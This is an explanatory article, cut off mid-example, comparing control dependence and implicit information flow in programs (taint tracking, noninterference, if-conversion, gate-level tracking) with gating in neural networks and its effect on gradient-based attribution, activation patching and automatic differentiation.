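# Control dependence and implicit information flow in programs, compared with nonlinear gating in neural networks

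## What are control dependence, implicit flow and gating?

A statement in a computer program has a control dependence on a branch when the branch's outcome determines whether the statement runs. Implicit flow is information that reaches a variable through this choice of path, without any statement copying it there. Compiler writers study control dependence because it limits how far they can reorder a program, and security researchers study implicit flow because a secret can leak through it. The neural networks behind current language models have no branch instructions inside a layer, but they do have gates, which are quantities that the network computes from its input and uses to scale or select other signals. Tracing an output back to its causes therefore seems to pose the same difficulty in both settings, though it takes some work to establish how similar they are.

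A program of three lines is enough to show the effect:

```
1   y := 0
2   if x > 0 then
3       y := 1
```

If x = 7, y ends as 1, and if x = −7, it ends as 0. Anyone who sees the final value of y can therefore tell whether x was positive, even though the program only assigns y the constants 0 and 1, never x or anything calculated from x. When x = −7, y keeps the value line 1 gave it before the program tested x, so the observer learns about x from the fact that line 3 did not execute.

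### Data dependence and control dependence

One operation has a data dependence on another when it uses a value that the other produced. *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, 1987) illustrates this with the pair A = B\*C and D = A\*E + 1. If the two lines were swapped, D would be computed from the wrong value of A. In the three-line program, the test in line 2 has a data dependence on whatever produced x. Line 3 has no data dependence because its right-hand side is a constant.

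What line 3 does have is a control dependence on line 2. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2010), in *Strict Control Dependence and Its Effect on Dynamic Information Flow Analyses*, give the informal version: a statement is control dependent on a condition if the branch outcome directly decides whether the statement executes. In a neatly indented program one can read this off the layout. Layout stops helping once a program contains jumps, so Ferrante and colleagues defined the relation on the control flow graph, whose nodes are statements and tests and whose arrows are the possible next steps. Adding a fourth line that prints y gives this graph:

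```
START → 1 → 2 —true→ 3 → 4 → STOP
            2 —false→ 4
```

Control dependence is defined using post-dominance. A node W post-dominates a different node V if every path from V to the end of the program passes through W. A node Y is control dependent on a node X if Y does not post-dominate X and there is a path from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node in between. Loosely, one branch out of X always leads to Y, and another may bypass it.

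| Statement | Does it post-dominate line 2? | Is it control dependent on line 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1, y := 0 | No, since no path leads back to it | No, for the same reason |
| Line 3, y := 1 | No, since the false exit goes round it | Yes |
| Line 4, print y | Yes, since both exits lead to it | No |

The definition also works for loops. The test at the head of a loop is control dependent on itself, because its outcome determines whether the program reaches the test again.

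Line 4 runs whatever x is, so it is not control dependent on the branch, but it still prints information about x. It uses a value that line 3 may have produced, line 3 is control dependent on line 2, and line 2 uses x. If an analysis leaves out the control dependence, nothing connects the printed value to x. Ferrante and colleagues put data and control dependence into a single graph for this sort of reason, although they were interested in optimization and parallel execution, not security. They also point out that no one can compute, for every program, the exact conditions under which an operation executes, so a compiler has to use a safe overestimate.

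### Explicit and implicit flow

Dependence holds between statements, while the concern in security is what can be learned about one variable from another. Ten years before the dependence graph, Denning and Denning (1977) distinguished explicit from implicit flow in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, and the field still uses this distinction. Information flows from x to y whenever a program transfers to y the content of x or something derived from it. The flow is explicit if the operations that produce it run regardless of the value of x, as in y := x + 1. It is implicit if the value of x determines whether the program executes a statement that transfers something to y, even something unrelated to x.

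In their example, x can only be 0 or 1. The program sets y to 1, then sets y to 0 if x is 0. When the program stops, y equals x whether or not the branch ran, so an implicit flow can copy a value exactly.

How much an implicit flow reveals about a secret depends on the condition tested. Bao and colleagues compare two programs that set an output to 1, one if a secret equals 1000 and the other if it exceeds 1000. An output of 1 reveals the exact secret in the first program, but only rules out values of 1000 or less in the second, which leaves many candidates. The three-line program is like the second, since it reveals one bit of information about a number that may have many bits.

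*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) gives a related example with a confidential variable h and a public variable l. One program assigns h mod 2 to l. Another replaces h with h mod 2, sets l to 0, and then sets l to 1 if h is 1. Both give l the same value, but the flow is explicit in the first program and implicit in the second. Whether a flow is implicit therefore depends on how the program is written, and the function from input to output does not determine it. This matters for neural networks because they consist entirely of arithmetic.

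Denning and Denning wanted a compiler to catch both sorts of flow before a program runs. They gave each variable a security class and had the compiler check, for every conditional, that information of the condition's class may flow to every variable that the body assigns. Because the check considers what the program's text permits, it can reject harmless code. For example, a rule against flows from z to y rejects a program that copies z into y only if x is both zero and nonzero, which can never happen. An exact check is impossible, because handling a statement such as "if f(x) halts then y := 0" would require solving the halting problem. Many practical tools instead accept missing some flows. Taint tracking marks chosen inputs and follows the marks through a program's operations, but it ignores implicit flows. *Explicit Secrecy*, by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, describes it as a pure analysis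 of data dependence.

### Noninterference compares two runs

All these definitions depend on the program's internal structure. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines interference by what users can observe. It models a system as a machine that accepts commands from users and shows each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a user u if removing all of G's commands from a sequence never changes what u sees after it. This must hold for every possible sequence, with the full and shortened versions run from the same starting state.

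For programs the same idea takes a simpler form. Sabelfeld and Myers describe it as a comparison of two executions that differ only in their confidential input: an attacker who watches the public side must not be able to tell them apart. Schoepe and colleagues write it over starting memories. Let m₁ and m₂ be two memories that agree on every public variable, and let the program run to completion from each, producing outputs ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The program satisfies noninterference if ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ for every such pair. (The restriction to runs that finish is a real one, since a program can also leak a secret by failing to stop.)

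If x is secret and an attacker can see the printed y, the inputs 7 and −7 are enough to show interference, because they give 1 and 0. The inputs 7 and 8 both give 1, but this doesn't rule out interference, because noninterference has to hold for all pairs. A single run that prints 1 with x = 7 could also have come from the program y := 1, which ignores x. The two programs can be told apart by their output only by changing x and running them again. Sabelfeld and Myers make the general point that confidentiality is a property of the set of all executable paths, not of any single path.

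Noninterference is also defined without reference to branches or copying, so one can apply it directly to a neural network by changing part of the input and checking whether the output changes. It usually will, so the definition alone distinguishes few cases, but it gives "depends on" the same meaning for programs and networks.

### Gates in a neural network

A transformer, the architecture behind most current large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token's position. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as the model's main communication channel. Each component reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding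 and the outputs of all the components that have written to that position so far. Selection happens inside the components, not in this sum, and there are two main types of component.

An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, write it as follows, leaving out constant offsets:

MLP(x) = φ(x W_up) W_down

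Here x is the vector that the layer reads, W_up and W_down are matrices of learned weights, and φ is a function that acts on each number separately. Every entry of x W_up belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. Call that entry z. The neuron adds φ(z) times its own row of W_down to the residual stream. If φ did nothing, the two matrices would merge into one and the layer would be linear. These are the usual choices for φ:

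- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.346 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

All of them have the form z · g(z), a signal multiplied by a gate. ReLU's gate is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the same test as in line 2 of the program. The gates of GELU and SiLU vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so a neuron with a moderately negative z still produces a small output.

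In these formulas the same number z supplies both the signal and the gate. A gated MLP separates them:

GatedMLP(x) = (φ(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. One set of weights now computes the signal and another computes the quantity that scales it, so the two can depend on different features of the input. Many recent language models use this form with SiLU as φ, a combination called SwiGLU. SiLU can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so the gate can amplify a signal or flip its sign as well as block it, which makes the word "gate" a little loose here.

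Attention heads move information between positions. From the vector x at each position, a head computes a query q = x W_Q, a key k = x W_K and a value v = x W_V, again with learned matrices. For a reading position i and a source position j it then calculates

score: s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

weight: α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

output: o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sums run over the positions that i may read from. A further matrix maps o_i back into the residual stream. The middle line is the softmax. It turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so one weight can grow only at the expense of others. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raise the last score to 2 and the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, although nobody touched the first two scores.

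Researchers divide an attention head into a query-key (QK) path, which determines where the head reads, and a value-output (OV) path, which carries what it reads. The attention weights α are the gates. With α fixed, the head's output is linear in the values.

Chen and colleagues fit both components into one template, φ(S)U, in which a selection φ(S) weights a set of values U. For attention, U depends on the input, since each value comes from the vector at some position. For the plain MLP, U is W_down, whose rows are the same for every input. An MLP neuron therefore writes a constant vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Line 3 also writes a constant, but it writes all or nothing, while an active ReLU neuron writes in proportion to z.

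Layer normalization also fits the definition of a gate. Most transformers divide the residual stream vector at each position by the standard deviation of its entries before a component uses it, so everything written to a position affects the scale of everything else there.

### Attribution, gradients and patching

Attribution assigns a score for how much an input or an internal component contributed to an output. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the list of slopes that give the output's rate of change with respect to each input. A gradient describes one run and inputs very close to it. In the three-line program, the slope of y with respect to x is zero wherever it exists. For example, a small change to x = 7 leaves y at 1.

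Other methods treat a gate as a constant, which makes it a frozen gate: it keeps the value it has on the given input while the method traces the signals that pass through it. Suppose a component outputs g · v, a gate times a signal, and a different input changes these to g′ and v′. The change in the output splits exactly into

g′v′ − gv = g(v′ − v) + (g′ − g)v′

The term g(v′ − v) is the change in the signal, scaled by the old gate value. The gate term, (g′ − g)v′, comes from the change in the gate itself. If the gate is frozen, only g(v′ − v) remains.

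Activation patching is more direct. A researcher replaces an internal value with the value from another input and runs the rest of the network again. A standard test sentence is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Alice". The researcher can record a head's output on a control sentence in which no name repeats, insert it into the run on the original sentence, and measure how far the model's preference for "Alice" falls. This requires roughly one run for every component or connection tested. Attribution patching avoids these repeated runs by using a first-order estimate of the effect, which is the difference between the two internal values multiplied by the gradient of the output at the original value. One backward pass computes that gradient for all components.

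Activation patching compares runs, as a test of noninterference does. Attribution patching takes its internal values from two runs but its slopes from only one, and a frozen gate also takes its value from a single run. In the three-line program, evidence from one run was not enough to determine whether y depended on x. Whether networks have the same problem depends on whether ReLU, GELU, gated MLPs and softmax act as branches do in a program, and whether holding them fixed hides what a branch would reveal.

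## Why does taint tracking miss implicit flows, and what does tracking them cost?

A dynamic taint tracker updates its marks at every operation while the program runs. The ordinary update rule follows data only. The result of an operation receives all the marks of its operands, and a constant has no marks to pass on. Hough and Bell (2021), in *A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships*, illustrate the weakness of this rule with a program like the following, in which x starts with the mark X and y with the mark Y:

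```
1   x := 4        (mark X)
2   y := 8        (mark Y)
3   z := x + y
4   q := 0
5   if y = 8 then
6       q := 1
```

Line 3 adds two marked numbers, so z receives both marks. Line 4 assigns a constant, so q has none. Line 5 compares y with 8, and the outcome inherits the mark Y. But the program never stores that outcome in a variable and uses it only to decide whether to run line 6. Line 6 assigns another constant, so q ends the run without a mark, even though it is 1 only because y was 8. A missing mark on a value that depends on marked input is called under-tainting.

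### Marking whatever a branch controls

The obvious repair is to add a second rule that gives any variable assigned under a marked condition the condition's marks as well. *Dytan* (Clause, Li and Orso, 2007) built this rule into a tool for compiled programs. Before the program runs, the tool finds each branch's nearest post-dominator, which is the point where the paths out of the branch rejoin. When execution reaches a branch, the tool adds the condition's marks to a list, and it removes them at the rejoining point. Each variable assigned in between receives the marks of the assignment's operands and all the marks on the list. In the program above, q now receives the mark Y.

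If y had been 7, however, the program would have skipped line 6, and the new rule would have had no assignment to mark, although q = 0 reveals that y is not 8. One might still hope that every flow would show up in at least one of the possible runs. A well-known program rules this out:

```
y := 1
z := 1
if x then y := 0
if y then z := 0
```

Here x is 0 (false) or 1 (true), and only x has a mark at the start. Both rules are in force.

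| Step | Run with x = 1 | Run with x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| y := 1, z := 1 | no marks on y or z | no marks on y or z |
| if x then y := 0 | y becomes 0 and receives the mark | skipped, so y stays 1 without a mark |
| if y then z := 0 | skipped, so z stays 1 without a mark | y has no mark, so z becomes 0 without a mark |
| End | z = 1, unmarked | z = 0, unmarked |

So z is an exact copy of x, but it has no mark in either run. With x = 1, the mark reaches y but goes no further, because the program assigns nothing under the marked condition. With x = 0, the mark never reaches y. Running the program on both inputs and collecting the marks on z would therefore not reveal the flow.

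### Why one run cannot settle the matter

A better rule for handling marks would not help either if it looked only at the steps the program executes, because, as with the three-line program, a program that leaks nothing can produce the same run. If we delete the assignment y := 0, the first conditional does nothing and z is always 0, but with x = 0 the altered program goes through exactly the same steps as the original. A monitor that marks z on this run raises a false alarm on the altered program, and one that doesn't mark z misses the leak in the original. The same argument works for x = 1 if we delete z := 0 instead.

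The monitor therefore needs information about code that did not run, some of which it can get from the program's text. Clause and colleagues adopted an earlier solution in which the tool finds variables assigned on only one side of a branch and adds a dummy assignment, such as y := y, on the other side. The dummy changes no values, but it lets the rule mark the variable. In the y/z program with x = 0, the dummy marks y, so the test of y is a marked condition and z receives the mark when it becomes 0. With x = 1, a second dummy, z := z, marks z after the test of y fails. The altered program does not assign y in the first conditional, so the tool adds no dummy for y and z gets no false mark.

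In real programs, it can be hard to tell which variables would have been assigned on the side of a branch that did not run. Machine code often computes the address it writes to, so Clause and colleagues restricted their tool to memory locations it could identify in advance. Bao and colleagues add that the two sides of a branch may call quite different sequences of functions, and that the list of omitted assignments may be very long even when a tool can find it. They also describe a debugging method that reruns the program with one branch forced the other way and checks whether the program then assigns the variable in question. This needs one rerun per suspected dependence, which is acceptable for debugging but not for monitoring a program as it runs.

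### What happens when every branch counts

To measure how much the control rule adds, Clause and colleagues marked web data in the Firefox browser and the input file in the compression program gzip, then counted the marked bytes in memory. Tracking data alone marked between 20% and almost 45% fewer bytes than tracking data and control together. In their unoptimized prototype, gzip ran about 30 times slower when tracking data alone and about 50 times slower when tracking both. The study did not check whether the extra marks were correct, so it does not show which policy is more accurate.

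Other evidence suggests that many of them are wrong, or at least useless. Hough and Bell report on two earlier debugging tools. Attariyan and Flinn's tool looked for the configuration setting behind an error, and it flagged almost all of the settings when it followed every control dependence. Clause and Orso's tool looked for the part of an input that makes a program fail, and for one application it selected almost all of roughly 15 million inputs. Marking values that depend little or not at all on the marked input is called over-tainting.

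Two small Java methods from Hough and Bell's paper show how this happens. The first copies text, replacing each plus sign with a space, and stops with an error if the text already contains a space. Because of the error exit, the paths out of the branch rejoin only at the end of the method. Once the method reads a plus sign, its mark stays on the list and spreads to every later character. In "Hello+World", each letter of "World" ends up with both its own mark and the plus sign's.

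The second method decodes web addresses, in which a percent sign and two digits stand for one character, so that "%48%69%21" becomes "Hi!". At each percent sign, the method moves its position counter two places further than usual. This move is conditional on the percent sign, so the counter picks up that sign's mark. The method then uses the counter to fetch every later character, so the "i" also carries the mark of the first percent sign, and the "!" also carries the marks of the first and second. With long inputs, nearly every character ends up with the marks of nearly everything before it.

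A static analysis examines the program's text before any run, so it can consider every path, including those a particular run would not take. Its drawback is that it can raise alarms about paths that could never occur. In *Implicit Flows*, King, Hicks and colleagues (2008) applied a static analysis to six pieces of security code in Java, three for logging in to a server and three for cryptography. Their tool treats the current place in the program as secret whenever the program has branched on a secret, and raises an alarm if anything public can change there. They then checked by hand whether the path behind each alarm could occur.

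| Kind of alarm | Alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit flows | 870 | 725 |
| of these, from ordinary conditionals | 46 | 14 |
| of these, from unchecked exceptions | 757 | 706 |

An unchecked exception is a run-time error, such as a reference to a missing object or to a place beyond the end of an array, that Java does not require the programmer to handle. Almost any line of Java can raise one in principle, and each possible crash is a branch. In the login code, for example, one line creates an array after the program has checked whether a username exists. If the array's length were negative, the program would crash, and an outsider could learn from the crash that the username is valid. The authors traced the calls themselves and established that the length can never be negative, but the tool couldn't determine this.

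In the same study, 145 of the 162 genuine leaks were implicit, and a tool that followed only data would have missed them. But four out of five alarms were false, and not all the genuine leaks were serious. Some revealed whether a username was valid, but only to someone who had already given the right password. The code was also chosen because implicit flows were expected to be common in it, so tracking them in other programs may well find fewer leaks for the same effort. However, ordinary conditionals had a false alarm rate of only 30%, which suggests that the false alarms had more to do with Java's exceptions than with implicit flow as such.

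### Choosing the branches that matter

Some applications can ignore branches. Clause and colleagues rebuilt a defence against attacks that overwrite a program's memory, using only data flow, and it stopped all 18 attacks in a standard test set. These attacks make the program copy the attacker's data to a sensitive place, and the ordinary rule tracks copying. Hough and Bell cite a study of JavaScript programs by Staicu and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion for security violations but found that detecting privacy leaks does require tracking implicit flows. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose which control dependences to track when an application needs some of them but tracking them all is impractical.

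Bao and colleagues keep a control dependence only if it is strict, meaning that when the statement runs, the two sides of the comparison must have been equal or must have differed by a constant known in advance. A statement inside the branch "if a = 10" depends on a about as tightly as if it had used a in a calculation, because any change to a would have sent the program the other way. The rule drops the dependence for "if a > 10", because many values of a would have led to the same branch. For the same reason, it drops the dependence on the test x > 0 in the three-line program of the previous section, so y stays unmarked.

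Strict dependences can arise without an equality test. Suppose a is an integer below 10, the program subtracts 1 from it, and the new value passes the test a > 7. The new value must then be 8. A loop that counts up in steps of one while i < end must stop with i equal to end, provided that it runs at least once. Bao and colleagues look for such cases at compile time by combining the conditions along the path. They add dummy assignments only to strict branches, which keeps the number of assignments manageable. In eleven benchmark programs, between 9% and 20% of the branches were strict.

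One of those programs plays chess and reads the starting position from a string such as "3rn2k/2pb1rpp/", in which letters are pieces, digits count empty squares and a slash ends a row. Bao and colleagues asked which characters determine that there is a pawn on c7. Tracking data dependences alone gives none of them, because the program looks each character up in a list and uses only the index of the match. Tracking all control dependences gives the whole string. Tracking only the strict ones gives the same answer a person would, "/2p", which is the slash before the row, the two empty squares and the pawn.

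They repeated this kind of comparison on eight programs and averaged the results. False positives are the share of reported inputs that are not in a reference set, and false negatives are the share of the reference set that the method missed.

| Dependences followed | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.16% | 75.10% |
| Data and strict control | 7.81% | 7.38% |
| Data and all control | 44.75% | 0.00% |

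Following strict dependences slowed the programs by 76% on average, compared with 294% for following all control dependences. The accuracy figures depend heavily on the reference set. Bao and colleagues built it by changing one input at a time, and they counted an input as relevant to an output only if *every* other value they tried changed the output or made it disappear. This closely resembles the definition of a strict dependence, so it was likely to favour their method. Under noninterference, a single change that affects the output is enough to make an input relevant. By that standard, some of the 44.75% would be real dependences, and the strict method would probably miss a good deal more than 7%. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that another definition would give different results.

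*DTA++* (Kang, McCamant and colleagues, 2011) selects branches from recorded runs. According to Hough and Bell's summary, it uses symbolic execution, which replaces the actual inputs with unknowns and collects the conditions an input must meet to follow a given path. If only one input value can follow a path, *DTA++* propagates marks along it. For example, a character that passes both c > 64 and c < 66 must have code 65. *DTA++* targets transformations that preserve information, such as a change of text encoding, where one can recover the input from the output even though the program never copied it.

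Hough and Bell argue that choosing the right branches to follow is not enough. In the plus-sign example, a tool that followed only the one branch it needs would still mark all of "World", because the mark stays on the list too long. Their own system, Conflux, also starts from equality tests but makes two further changes. One is that a branch outcome affects only the statements that the program can reach solely through that outcome. In the plus-sign method, the only such statement is the line that writes the space.

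The other change deals with loops. In the percent-sign method, the line that moves the counter changes the same variable in the same way each time it runs, and many different input characters could have triggered it. The line that writes a decoded character fills a new place in the output each time, so it belongs to one particular percent sign. Conflux distinguishes the two lines by checking which statements use the same values on every pass through the loop. If the condition changes from pass to pass and the assignment does not, Conflux does not apply the mark. The decoded characters keep the mark of their own percent sign, and the counter stays unmarked.

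Hough and Bell tested four policies on 48 tasks in which Java libraries encode or decode text. Each output character in these tasks clearly represents particular input characters, so they could write down the correct marks in advance. They scored each policy with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls with each missing or extra mark.

| Policy | Tasks with the best F1 (ties included) | Tasks with false positives |
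|---|---|---|
| Data only | 23 | 0 |
| Data and all control | 3 | 45 |
| Data and strict control | 21 | 28 |
| Conflux | 43 | 2 |

As the input grew from 8 to 1,024 characters or other units, Conflux's score stayed constant on 46 of the tasks, while the score of the policy that follows every branch fell towards zero on nearly all of them. These tasks involve encoding and decoding, which Conflux is designed to handle, yet it still misses some flows. Programs that encode non-English characters often decide what to encode by checking whether a character falls within a range. Conflux ignores range checks, and on all five tasks of this type it scored no better than data tracking alone. Hough and Bell also exclude programs written to evade the analysis, which is a serious limitation when the goal is to protect secrets, though a minor one for debugging.

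### Counting bits instead of marks

All these methods decide for each branch whether a mark passes. Quantitative information flow instead measures how much an observer learns. If a secret has N equally likely values, and n of them are still possible after the observer sees the output, then the output has revealed log₂(N/n) bits. An output that rules nothing out reveals zero bits, and a program satisfies noninterference if this is true of every output. In the y/z program, x has two possible values and z leaves only one, so z reveals one bit, which is all the information in x. King and colleagues' tool would reject a program that sets a public variable to 1 in both arms of a branch on a secret, although the measured leak is zero.

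The method also quantifies the earlier comparison of the tests secret = 1000 and secret > 1000. Suppose the secret can be any 16-bit whole number, from 0 to 65,535, and the program outputs 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the test secret = 1000 succeeds, one candidate remains and the observer learns log₂(65,536/1) = 16 bits. If the test secret > 1000 succeeds, 64,535 candidates remain and the observer learns log₂(65,536/64,535), or about 0.02 bits. The last column weights the two outcomes by how often they occur.

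| Test | Bits revealed by output 1 | Bits revealed by output 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| secret = 1000 | 16 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| secret > 1000 | 0.02 | 6.03 | 0.11 |
| secret > 32,767 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the three branches, strict control dependence keeps only the equality test, which reveals the least on average. It drops the threshold in the middle of the range, which reveals a full bit every time, the highest average possible for a two-way branch. A rule based on the current run can therefore rank branches in the opposite order from one based on all possible runs.

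Small leaks can also add up. King and colleagues describe a program that compares a secret with a number chosen by the attacker and prints which is larger. An attacker who halves the range of candidates with each guess needs 16 comparisons to find a 16-bit secret, none of which tests for equality.

An exact count, however, requires knowing how many secrets lead to each output, which means knowing how the program behaves on every secret, so practical tools use estimates. Hough and Bell describe one by McCamant and Ernst that treats the program as a network of channels with limited capacity and calculates the maximum amount of secret information that could pass through it. Another, SpanDex by Cox and colleagues, estimates how much each branch in a program running on an Android phone reveals about a password and uses the estimate to decide whether to pass the mark on.

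Hough and Bell doubt that small amounts of information explain why over-tainting is a nuisance. The assignment y := x mod 2 passes on only one bit of x, yet people expect a taint tracker to mark y. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between marks that travel with data, which describe what happened in a run, and marks that come from branches, which also depend on what would have happened if the branch had gone the other way. A count of bits cannot express this difference, because an explicit and an implicit flow can reveal the same information, as in Sabelfeld and Myers's two programs for h mod 2.

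## What happens to an implicit flow when a branch becomes arithmetic?

Whether a flow is explicit or implicit depends on how the program is written, so a compiler can turn one into the other without changing the results. The standard technique is if-conversion. Allen, Kennedy and colleagues (1983) developed a systematic method for it in *Conversion of Control Dependence to Data Dependence*, although they were not concerned with security. They wanted to translate ordinary Fortran programs for vector machines, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers at once. Such translators used data dependences to determine which statements they could rearrange, and this method did not account for control dependences.

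Their method removes the jumps from a program and stores the outcome of each test in a logical variable. Each statement that a branch controlled then has its own condition, and the variables in that condition count as inputs to the statement.

One can go a step further and remove the condition as well. Let c be 1 if the test succeeds and 0 if it fails. The program calculates both alternatives, a and b, and selects one by arithmetic:

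y = c·a + (1 − c)·b

In this form the three-line program from the first section becomes:

```
1   y := 0
2   c := (x > 0)
3   y := c·1 + (1 − c)·y
```

All three lines now run for every x. Line 3 uses c, which is computed from x, so y is data-dependent on x, and a taint tracker that follows only data dependences will mark y. It marks y even when x = −7, where the original program skipped its assignment and the tracker had nothing to mark.

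The same rewriting deals with the y/z program from the previous section, in which z ended as an unmarked copy of x. Its two conditionals become

```
y := x·0 + (1 − x)·1
z := y·0 + (1 − y)·1
```

The first line sets y to 1 − x and the second sets z to 1 − y, so z equals x and receives the mark whether x is 0 or 1. The harmless program that could go through the same steps as the original differs from the converted program in every run, because it never assigns y from x, and its z has no mark. After conversion, every run includes the alternative that the branch would have skipped, so a monitor can take it into account.

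If-conversion makes the program do the work of both sides, so both must be safe to run and certain to finish. The marks also become less accurate in some cases. Suppose c is 0 and only a has a mark. Then y equals b, but the ordinary rule still gives y the mark of a, because a is an operand. In the original program, the assignment from a would not have run. If-conversion therefore removes under-tainting but can introduce over-tainting, unless the tracker uses the values as well as the marks.

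### Tracking marks through logic gates

Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009), in *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, built a tracker that does consider values. It works on the logic gates of a processor, the basic circuits that compute AND, OR and NOT on single bits. Each bit has a mark, and each logic gate has a second circuit beside it that computes the mark of its output.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the same as multiplying them. Suppose input b has a mark and input a does not. Tiwari and colleagues decide whether the output needs a mark by checking whether changing b could change the output.

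| a (unmarked) | b (marked) | Output | Output if b were the other value | Does the output get a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

If a is an unmarked 0, the output is 0 whatever b is, so a mark on b doesn't reach the output. The full rule marks the output if b is marked and a is 1, if a is marked and b is 1, or if both are marked. This is a very small-scale test of noninterference, since it compares the outputs for all possible values of the marked inputs. The comparison is easy for one logic gate with four input combinations, but a table for the whole processor, which had 769 bits of state, would need about 2⁷⁶⁹ rows. Tiwari and colleagues therefore assembled the tracker from the rules for small circuits.

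The difference matters even in a one-bit counter that flips between 0 and 1 and returns to 0 on a reset signal. Each value depends on the last, so under the ordinary rule a counter that is marked once stays marked forever. The more precise rule clears the mark when an unmarked reset signal forces the counter to 0.

A multiplexer is the circuit that corresponds to if-conversion. It has two inputs, a and b, and a select line s. On bits, it computes s·a + (1 − s)·b, which is a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. If s is unmarked, the output has the same mark as the selected input. If s is marked, the output is marked too, unless a and b are unmarked and equal, because then changing s does not change the output.

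Building the multiplexer's rule from the rules for its gates loses a little of this precision, though the errors only add unnecessary marks. The circuit has two AND gates feeding an OR gate. If a and b are both 1 and s has a mark, the AND gates output s and its opposite, both marked. One of these outputs is always 1, so the OR gate's output cannot change, but the OR gate's rule marks it anyway because it treats the two inputs as independent.

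Adding these circuits to an ordinary processor would not have been enough, as this program shows:

```
1   if X = 0, jump to line 3
2   R1 := 1
3   R2 := 1
```

Suppose X is marked. R1 depends on X, while R2 appears not to. But the jump changes the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, so the program counter becomes marked too. It stays marked because each address is computed from the previous one. The program counter also determines which register the processor writes to, so the mark spreads to every register. This spread is only partly a false alarm, because X affects when line 3 runs, and an observer with a clock could learn something about X from that.

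Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed a processor without conditional jumps. It uses predication, in which an instruction specifies a one-bit register. A multiplexer writes back the new value if that bit is 1 and the old value if it is 0, as line 3 of the converted program does. If the bit has a mark, the destination gets a mark too, whether the bit is 1 or 0.

Other parts of programming became more awkward. Loops must run a fixed number of times, and a program cannot calculate a memory address from data. In the group's version of the AES encryption algorithm, replacing one byte means going through all 256 entries of a table, whereas an ordinary program would go straight to the right entry. The tracking circuits made the processor 70% larger but reduced its maximum clock speed only from 131 to 129 MHz.

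### The derivative of a selection

A mark records only whether a value can change, while attribution in a neural network is about how much it changes. The selection formula can answer this as well. For small changes da, db and dc, the product rule gives

dy = c·da + (1 − c)·db + (a − b)·dc

The first two terms are the changes in the two signals, each scaled by its share of the selection. The last term, the gate term, is zero if a equals b, just as a marked select line in the multiplexer has no effect if the inputs are unmarked and equal.

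Freezing c sets dc to zero and removes the gate term. A hard threshold has the same effect almost everywhere, since c is constant on either side of it. If-conversion gives y a data dependence on x, so a taint tracker can detect the flow. But the converted three-line program still has a slope of zero at x = 7, so the gradient does not reveal it.

For changes of any size, the exact formula is

y′ − y = c(a′ − a) + (1 − c)(b′ − b) + (a′ − b′)(c′ − c)

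where the primes stand for the values after the change. If x goes from −7 to 7, the alternatives stay at a = 1 and b = 0 while c goes from 0 to 1. The first two terms are zero and the gate term is (1 − 0)(1 − 0) = 1, which is the whole change in y.

### The "if problem" in automatic differentiation

Automatic differentiation turns a program for a function into one for its derivative by applying the rules of calculus to each operation. Researchers use it to train neural networks and to compute gradients for attribution. *A Program whose Automatic Derivative is Wrong on All Inputs* (University of Washington PLSE, 2026) explains that automatic differentiation handles a branch by differentiating each side and leaving the condition unmodified. In the notation above, this gives c·da + (1 − c)·db, so automatic differentiation treats every branch condition as a frozen gate.

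The rule is correct if the condition does not depend on the quantity of interest. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the selection formula. If c is fixed at 0, the slope with respect to a is zero, so the derivative is still correct if the program never runs that side. When the condition does depend on the input, the derivative of the side that ran may not be the derivative of the function. Beck and Fischer called this the "if problem" in 1994.

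Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, give a minimal case:

```
if x = 0 then return 0
else return x
```

This program returns x for every input, so its slope should be 1 everywhere. At x = 0, though, automatic differentiation takes the first side, which returns a constant, and gives a slope of 0. The missing slope comes from the gate term in the exact formula, where c is the test x = 0, and the two sides are a = 0 and b = x. When x moves from 0 to a small number h, the first two terms are zero and the gate term is (0 − h)(0 − 1) = h, which is the entire change in the output.

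Widely used linear algebra routines contain code similar to this example. They often take a shortcut when one factor in a multiplication is 0 or 1, and the computed derivative with respect to that factor is then zero.

UW PLSE extends the error to every input a computer can represent. Leaving out the cases for zero, negative numbers and numbers from 2 upwards, its program is:

```
f(x):   if x = 1   return 1
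        if x < 1   return 0.5 · f(2x)
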